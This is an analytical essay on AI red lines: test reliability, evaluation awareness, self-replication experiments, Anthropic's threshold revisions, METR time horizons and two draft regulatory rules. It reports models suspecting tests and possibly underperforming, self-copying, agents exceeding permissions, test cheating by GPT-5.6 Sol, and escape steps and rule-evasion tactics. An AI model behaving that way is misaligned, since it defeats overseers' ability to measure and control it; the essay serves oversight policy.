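A capability test is useful only if harmless models tend to fail it. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. If 95% of dangerous models pass her test and 20% of harmless ones do, a pass raises that chance to about 35%, which is a good reason to investigate. A few years later, harmless models have improved, and 95% of them pass, along with 99% of dangerous ones. With the same test and the same pass mark, a pass now raises the chance from 10% to only 10.4%.

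Anthropic described this problem in biology in February 2026. Its models knew enough to pass most of the tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't show that the risk was high either. The company had supported a long laboratory trial with volunteers, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

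When a test can no longer show that a model is below a threshold, the outcome depends on who has the burden of proof. Since October 2024, Anthropic had required itself to make a positive case that a model was well short of a threshold. In May 2025 it couldn't make that case for biological weapons, so it applied ASL-3 safeguards without establishing that they were necessary. If a regulator adopted the same threshold but required officials to prove that a model had crossed it, the same evidence would not trigger the safeguards.

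### Models that suspect a test

A model's behaviour in a test is also poor evidence if the model behaves differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. The paper reports that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

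Safety and capability tests are less reliable when a model identifies them as likely tests. The model may behave better in a safety test than it would in ordinary use, and it may score below its ability in a capability test if it has learned that high scores lead to restrictions.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it does not treat as possible tests, and never in the others. If researchers ran 500 safety tests and the model treated none of them as possible tests, they would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one bad act. If it treated 96% of them that way, only 20 would show its ordinary behaviour, and the chance would fall to about 18%.

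The 96% figure doesn't prove that the model changed its behaviour, because a model that suspects a test may behave the same way in real use. But a clean test result alone can't show that a model is on the safe side of a line, and counting a model's stated suspicions would miss any that it doesn't express. Researchers can also look at records of real use, where a model has less reason to suspect a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

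### The self-replication claims

In December 2024 Pan and colleagues, at Fudan University in Shanghai, posted *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*. They took two models that anyone can download, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, gave each tools for running commands on a computer, and told it to replicate itself. Meta's model produced a separate working copy in 5 of 10 trials and Alibaba's in 9 of 10. In a second paper in March 2025, the team reported that 11 of the 32 systems it tested had replicated themselves.

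The models appear to have crossed the red line in the Beijing statement, which covers the mere ability to copy. But Pan and colleagues had asked for the copies, so the models did not cross a red line that prohibits only copying without permission.

The experiments also left out most of what would make self-replication dangerous. The models had access to their own files and a suitable computer, whereas a model escaping from a company would have to steal its files, find money, rent or break into other machines, and stay hidden. In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute published RepliBench, which tests these steps separately. The best model did well on 15 of 20 groups of tasks, including renting cloud computers. But models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive efforts to remove them, and the institute concluded that they did not yet pose a credible threat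 of self-replication. Models have improved a great deal since then.

Pan and colleagues were probably wrong to announce that models had crossed the line people were worried about, but nobody was responsible for deciding whether the announcement was wrong. The Beijing statement named no body to investigate a reported crossing and no consequence if the report was true. Meta and Alibaba couldn't have recalled the models, since people had already downloaded them. By contrast, police must act on a positive roadside breath test, even if a laboratory later finds the driver was under the limit.

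Anthropic had downgraded its threshold for self-replication two months before the first paper appeared. The company may have been right that the ability wasn't dangerous at that level, but the downgrade left even less of a line to enforce.

### A threshold that Anthropic says it has met

Anthropic has recently rewritten its threshold for automated AI research and had trouble measuring models against it. Until February 2026, the lower of two thresholds covered a model that could fully replace a junior researcher working remotely. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to identify the main risks from a model pursuing goals its developers didn't intend and explain how it had reduced them.

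On 10 February Anthropic (2026) said that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It published a sabotage risk report on the model anyway. Two weeks later it removed the lower threshold from its policy and kept a version of the higher one, which a model would cross if it could compress two years of AI progress into one.

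Anthropic then revised the definition twice. In April it explained that it meant the speed at which AI improves, not the productivity of its researchers. In July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, it excluded the case in which AI tools only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose AI used to improve by 10 units a year, but the easy discoveries are gone and it would now improve by only 5 without AI tools. If the tools bring it back to 10, they have doubled the speed, but Anthropic wouldn't count this as crossing the threshold. It reasoned that the threshold was meant to mark the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace isn't a sign of that. The distinction is sensible, but it also made the threshold harder to cross.

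Only a week separated that revision from 15 July, the date to which the August risk report applied. In the public version, Anthropic concluded that the acceleration was less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted text, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. Nobody can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%, so 1.97 can't meaningfully be called below 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models hadn't crossed it.

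On 10 November Anthropic declared the threshold met, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on observations of current models. Acting on expectations is wise when evidence arrives late, because by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished. But Zinner found the announcement only in an amended prospectus, the document a company gives investors before selling shares, not on the company's news or policy pages. METR had also noted that Anthropic's redactions kept it from publishing some of the company's forecasts, so outsiders can't check the reasoning.

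At this threshold, the 2026 policy calls for detailed logs of AI development, ambitious security research, more thorough testing and an outside review, but it doesn't require a pause. Anthropic told investors that it was still evaluating the implications.

Then, on 30 November, Anthropic went further than its policy required. It was delaying the training of its latest model because of safety concerns, ABC News reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), and it was holding back its next release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price jumped at the news. In September, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier,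 Part 2* (2026) sets out his voluntary steps and principles for legislation.

The delay counts against the most cynical reading of the February rewrite. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic unlikely to pause even when it was promising to, but it has now paused with no such promise in place. Its shares also rose, which suggests that caution isn't always as expensive as companies fear, though one day's trading is weak evidence. But Anthropic (2026) still listed the July text as its current policy on 2 December, and no published rule required the pause or requires it to continue.

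### Honest revision or a line that moved

On 18 November the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and a coalition of other signers published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accused Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". They concluded that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people had signed within a week, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic began selling shares to the public the day after the statement appeared, and raised more than $81 billion.

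The signers disagree about much else. They include Nate Soares, who runs an institute that warns of human extinction, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to advance faster. Their differences make it hard to dismiss the statement as the work of one faction, but also mean they probably couldn't agree on what Anthropic should do instead. Some run AI companies and might gain if a competitor's reputation suffered. "Quietly" is an unfair description of the February rewrite, which Anthropic announced and explained at length on its website. It much better describes how Anthropic disclosed in November that it had met its research threshold.

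Anthropic's defenders can say that the company wrote its policy when language models did little more than chat, and that any guesses about an unfamiliar technology will be partly wrong. Under the old promise, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could also stop the business, so staff would be tempted to find that it hadn't. Under the new policy, the company can admit that a risk is high and explain why it is continuing. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to think it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its limits than to make a promise it wouldn't have kept.

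Anthropic has also kept its existing safeguards and must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It has met at least one of its new voluntary goals early. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October 2026 the company finished building a system that could find ways round its biological-weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outside hackers it pays to do so. Its target was January 2027.

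Critics reply that a promise to stop is useful only if it holds when stopping is costly. Anthropic kept its promise to pause while it could put the required safeguards in place at reasonable cost, and withdrew it when the next set looked too expensive. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose changes, and its board approves them after consulting a trust that the company set up. Everyone involved can be sincere and still share an interest in the outcome. The public has also lost a possible warning. Williams and Freund point out that if a leading company had stopped work because of a published commitment, it would have been a credible signal of danger and might have prompted governments to act. A report that calls a risk unacceptable and then explains why the company is going ahead anyway won't have the same effect.

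The critics are right about the red line, even if Anthropic was right to change its policy. A company that learns its early guesses were wrong should change its plans, and Anthropic's stated reasons for most of the changes are respectable. But people outside a company can't rely on a limit that the company can remove after deciding, on evidence they may not see, that keeping it is unwise. Anthropic partly accepts this, and wrote in its February policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which companies must prove their systems safe and whether they have done so. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) welcomed Amodei's warning about commercial races but asked why anybody should let the industry police itself, particularly on the advice of the company that was winning.

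### The end-of-2026 deadline

The Global Call for AI Red Lines proposed an international agreement by the end of 2026. By early December, governments had announced no such agreement.

Existing commitments are much weaker. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below them. No government can enforce this promise, and Anthropic's February rewrite is hard to reconcile with it. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a binding treaty, but on red lines it only requires each country to assess whether it needs a ban or moratorium on certain uses. In August 2025, a month before the Call, the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and a yearly meeting of governments to discuss it, but neither can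 impose limits.

The closest thing to a concrete proposal in the last weeks of the year came from a company. The principles in Amodei's November essay include outside testing, evaluators who work inside AI companies with the same access as employees, and a legal speed limit to prevent full self-improvement (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had both responded favourably to the September essay. Their support makes a law more likely, but legislators should remember that they would be taking advice on the limit from people whose own companies it would restrict.

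A missed deadline doesn't show that an agreement is impossible. The Call allowed 15 months, which is very little time for a treaty. Governments negotiated the Montreal Protocol, which limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, in about nine months of formal talks ending in September 1987. But they had already signed a framework treaty in 1985 and could measure how much of each chemical a factory made.

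## Drafting a red line for AI autonomy: a worked example

AI autonomy has no measure as simple as a factory's output of chemicals. A government that wanted to limit it would first have to choose a measure, and then a threshold, a consequence for crossing it and someone to apply the rule. The two draft rules below illustrate these choices and are not recommendations.

### Able and allowed

An AI system's ability to act without help is different from its permission to do so. A newly qualified surgeon may be able to remove an appendix alone, but her hospital still makes her wait for a supervisor. A payroll program can't plan anything, but a company may let it move millions of pounds without anyone's approval.

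A regulator may need one line on what an AI system is permitted to do and another on what it is able to do. If she limits only permission, she relies on the system to stay within what it's allowed to do, and OpenAI's agents didn't in July. A more capable system can do more harm when it exceeds its permissions. If she limits only ability, she does nothing about a mediocre system whose owner has put it in charge of something important. Permission is also easier to check, because whoever grants it can record doing so, whereas ability has to be estimated.

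### Measuring ability in hours

METR measures how hard a task is by how long a skilled person needs to do it. A system's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it should complete half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation pays specialists to attempt its tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI system six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

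chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the horizon and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the system should complete 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour ones.

The horizon measures how long tasks take people, not how long a system can work alone. AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can do, so a system with a 160-hour horizon might need only a few days for a month's work. The human times also come from people new to the project, and an employee who knew it well would be quicker.

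The figures for the first four models below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Error range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
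| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The last range is so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models failed. None of its roughly 230 tasks would have taken a person more than 30 hours, according to a METR research note (2026). In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about 40 hours, a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. That is faster than Cotra expected in January, when her median forecast for the longest horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours and she gave about a one-in-five chance to anything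 above 40.

### How far to trust the hours

For long tasks, the human times are mostly estimates. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 that would take eight hours or more, and Faisal reports that most of the times in the November set are also estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, found that a consistent error in the human times as large as the variation between people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. Counting people's failed attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time hardly changed in any version of the analysis.

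The doubling time depends on which years are included. METR's January figures put it at 196 days over 2019 to 2025, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Equal multiples of human time may also not be equal increases in difficulty for an AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems and found that the tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the tenfold increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Nobody knows whether going from 40 hours to 160 will be more like the easy step or the hard one.

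Cheating is another difficulty. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the tests more often than any other public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted its attempts to cheat.

The most serious criticism is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, because a computer must be able to mark the answers. Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked models to design new tests for its staff to use, and the staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). However, the best recent model reached "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it. Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects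 of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a second measure, taken from the company's own work. In October, its agents completed without help an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours. Their success varied widely by type of task. According to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

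If success falls as tasks get longer, OpenAI's agents succeed half the time on tasks that take a person around two or three hours, compared with about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra on METR's tasks. The gap is wider at 80% success, where Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the task lengths estimated from METR's chart are 33 times those inside OpenAI and 41 times those inside Google.

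Part of this gap may come from how staff choose tasks. They probably hand over harder ones as the agents improve, and some may be impossible. But Naam is right that a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean an AI system can replace an employee for a week.

For a red line, though, METR's tasks are probably the better guide. Breaking into a computer and speeding up a training run have results that a machine can check, and they are among the abilities a regulator most needs to watch. A system could be dangerously good at them and still be poor at designing a useful test.

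### Working back from the line

Suppose the regulator decides that no developer should use a system with a horizon of 160 hours, a month of full-time work, until certain safeguards are in place. If she waits for a test to show 160 hours, the safeguards will come too late. She therefore needs an action level, a lower value at which preparations must begin:

A = L × 2^(−(i + s)/d) / m

Here A is the action level, L the line, i the number of months between tests, s the months needed to prepare the safeguards, d the doubling time in months and m an allowance for measurement error.

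A developer's best system might score just under A in one test and exceed A the next day. Nobody would find out until the next test, i months later, and the safeguards would take another s months. In that time the horizon would double (i + s)/d times. Dividing by m allows for a true horizon m times the measured one.

With L = 160 hours, i = 3, s = 5, d = 4 and m = 2, the eight months of delay allow two doublings, so we divide 160 hours by four to get 40. Halving that for measurement error gives an action level of 20 hours. With the latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the action level is about 17 hours.

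The value of 2 for m comes from METR's research note, which says that the choice of tasks alone often creates an error of that size in either direction. A value of 2 would not have covered the upper estimate for Opus 4.6, which was 5.5 times the central one. The table shows how much each assumption matters.

| Months between tests | Doubling time | Measurement factor | Action level |
|---|---|---|---|
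| 3 | 4 months | 2 | 20 hours |
| 3 | 3.6 months (latest) | 2 | 17 hours |
| 3 | 6.4 months (2019 to 2025) | 2 | 34 hours |
| 3 | 2.9 months (since 2024, January estimate) | 2 | 12 hours |
| 3 | 3.6 months | 5.5 | 6 hours |
| 1 | 3.6 months | 2 | 25 hours |
| 3 | 1.8 months | 2 | 4 hours |

Current models have already passed the action level. GPT-6 Astra's measured horizon of about 40 hours exceeds every value in the table. It is still below the 160-hour line, and would be even if its true horizon were twice as long. On OpenAI's measure of real work, however, the company's agents are below every value in the table, so whether they have passed the action level depends on which tasks are measured.

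The regulator would also have to act before a test shows that a model has reached the line. If the true horizon may be twice the measured one, the regulator has to act when a test shows 80 hours. In drink-driving tests, the allowance for error works the other way, in the driver's favour. At the latest doubling time, models will go from 40 hours to 80 in 3.6 months. Safeguards that take five months to prepare would not be ready by then, so a legislature that adopted this line today might have to keep the newest models out of use for a while.

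The formula assumes steady growth, but new models don't arrive steadily. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its measured horizon, whereas a four-month doubling time predicts an increase of about 50% over that period. Some of that jump may be noise.

Growth may also speed up. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that because AI systems now do much of the work of improving AI, each improvement could bring the next one sooner. If the doubling time halved, the action level would be about 4 hours (last row of the table), which Opus 4.5 had passed by the end of 2025.

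### The two rules

The draft should require permission for an act that leaves a record. Starting a training run for a successor model is a good candidate, since it takes many chips and the developer's computers log it. It also matters more than most acts, because if AI systems could train their own successors without asking, people would lose a natural point at which to stop. The 2024 Beijing statement proposed a red line in the same place.

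| | Ability rule | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Using a system with a time horizon of 160 hours or more outside a sealed test environment before the regulator has confirmed its safeguards | Letting an AI system start a training run for a successor model without a named person's approval of that run |
| Who must obey | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, including one for internal use only | The same developers, for every run above 10²⁴ operations, whatever its stated purpose |
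| Test | An independent evaluator measures the horizon every three months on tasks the developer hasn't seen, and checks it against records of staff tasks that agents finished unaided | An inspector compares the log of approvals with the computers' own log of training runs |
| Trigger | Action level: a measured 17 hours. Line: a measured 80 hours | A run with no approval dated before it began |
| Consequence | At 17 hours, the developer has five months to install protection against theft, monitoring of its agents and a tested way to shut them down. At 80, use outside the test environment stops until the regulator confirms that these work | The developer stops the run, locks away the resulting model and reports within 72 hours. Nobody may use the model until the regulator has investigated |
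| Decision-maker | The evaluator reports the number. The regulator applies the consequence and cannot waive it | The named person decides on the run. The regulator decides whether there was a breach |
| Procedure for change | Only the legislature can change the 160 hours. The regulator recalculates both triggers once a year and publishes the effect of any change to the tasks | Only the legislature can loosen the rule. The regulator can lower the 10²⁴ figure after public notice |

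The permission rule applies to any run above 10²⁴ operations, whatever its purpose, because a developer could dispute whether a run is for a successor. Reaching that threshold would take about 1,000 of the chips assumed earlier a month, so a researcher's small experiments don't need a signature.

### Ways round them

A developer could get round the ability rule by dividing a 160-hour job into 40 four-hour pieces and giving each piece to a separate copy of the system. If no piece is repeated, each copy would need to succeed about 98.3% of the time to have an even chance of finishing the whole job. The copies can be far less reliable if someone can check each piece and repeat the failures, and checking is easiest on the kind of work that models do best. The evaluator should therefore test whole teams of agents with the tools they normally use.

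METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could share them out. That is sensible for measuring difficulty. But searching 1,000 companies' computers for a weak password is the same kind of job, so a system with a one-hour horizon could do a great deal of damage that the ability rule would not cover at all.

Developers will also want tests that produce a low score. They might argue for messier tasks, shorter human times or a smaller computing budget for each attempt, and they could find a respectable reason for each. A model that recognises a test may also hold back. Letting an independent evaluator choose the tasks helps, but good long tasks require a lot of human work. Timing three people on each of 20 tasks that take 160 hours would require 9,600 hours, or about five years of one person's work, and some attempts would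 fail.

The evaluator also has to be independent in practice. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's summary of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic had the chance to edit the summary in which METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step up on checkable tasks, though METR approved the final text. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It helps that METR could say so, but a law would have to give the evaluator a right to the evidence and let the regulator see all of it, even if the public could not.

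The weak point of the permission rule is that people may approve requests without reading them, and a log of approvals can't show whether they did. The 10²⁴ floor helps by keeping requests rare, since a manager can read two a month but won't read 50 a day. She may also have to rely on a summary written by an AI system, with no other way to understand the run. The regulator could test approvers by occasionally submitting deliberately flawed requests and recording how many they approve, as airports test baggage screeners with images of fake weapons. Even careless approval is of some use, because a run that no one requested would still lack a signature, and investigators would know whom to question about the others.

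A developer could use splitting to evade the permission rule too, by dividing a large run into ten smaller ones, each just under 10²⁴ operations and each continuing from where the last stopped. To prevent this, the regulator would have to add together all the training that went into the same model.

Neither rule applies to a developer in a country that hasn't adopted it, and neither can recall a model that people have already downloaded. Suppose a developer outside the rules is six months behind. At the latest doubling time, its horizon is a little under a third of the leaders', and it will reach 160 hours six months after they do. The ability rule would give the world about six months to prepare, or less if the outsider caught up while the leaders waited. Neither rule covers a developer that uses fewer than 10²⁵ operations, even in a country that has adopted both, and better algorithms will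 let such a developer do more each year.

### Marking the draft

| Test of a defensible line | Ability rule | Permission rule |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks something that matters | Partly | Partly |
| People can check which side a case is on | Fails | Passes |
| Defensible against the nearest alternatives | Fails | Passes for the approval, fails for the 10²⁴ floor |
| Acceptable to people who disagree morally | Partly | Mostly |
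| Changes only by a known procedure | Partly | Passes |

Both rules do less well on the first test because they rely on imperfect proxies. They treat success on long, tidy tasks as evidence of how far a system could get alone, and a signature as evidence that a person was in control. But a system could succeed on such tasks without being able to get far alone, and a person could sign without being in control.

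The ability rule fails most badly on the second test. With an error range like that of Opus 4.6, a developer couldn't tell before the evaluator arrived whether its system was well below the action level or not far short of the line. Drivers have a similar problem with blood alcohol, but a laboratory can measure it to within a few milligrams.

On the third test, a line at 160 hours is hard to defend because nothing distinguishes a system at 160 hours from one at 150. A month of work is a round figure, but so are a week and a year. Moving the line from a month to a year of work, about 2,000 hours, would also delay when systems reach it by only about 13 months at the latest doubling time. "No run without approval" is much easier to defend because, like "no nuclear weapons", it is a focal point.

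People who fear losing control of AI and people who mainly want someone to blame when things go wrong can both support requiring a named approver. Those who think nobody should build self-improving AI can accept this only as better than nothing, since one signature can start the run. The ability rule will have fewer supporters, because it can take a useful product off the market before it has hurt anyone.

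On the fifth test, the legislature controls the number in the ability rule but not what that number means. When METR changed its tasks in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. If a similar change raised a system's score from 52 hours to 80, its developer would have to stop using it, even though neither the system nor the law had changed.
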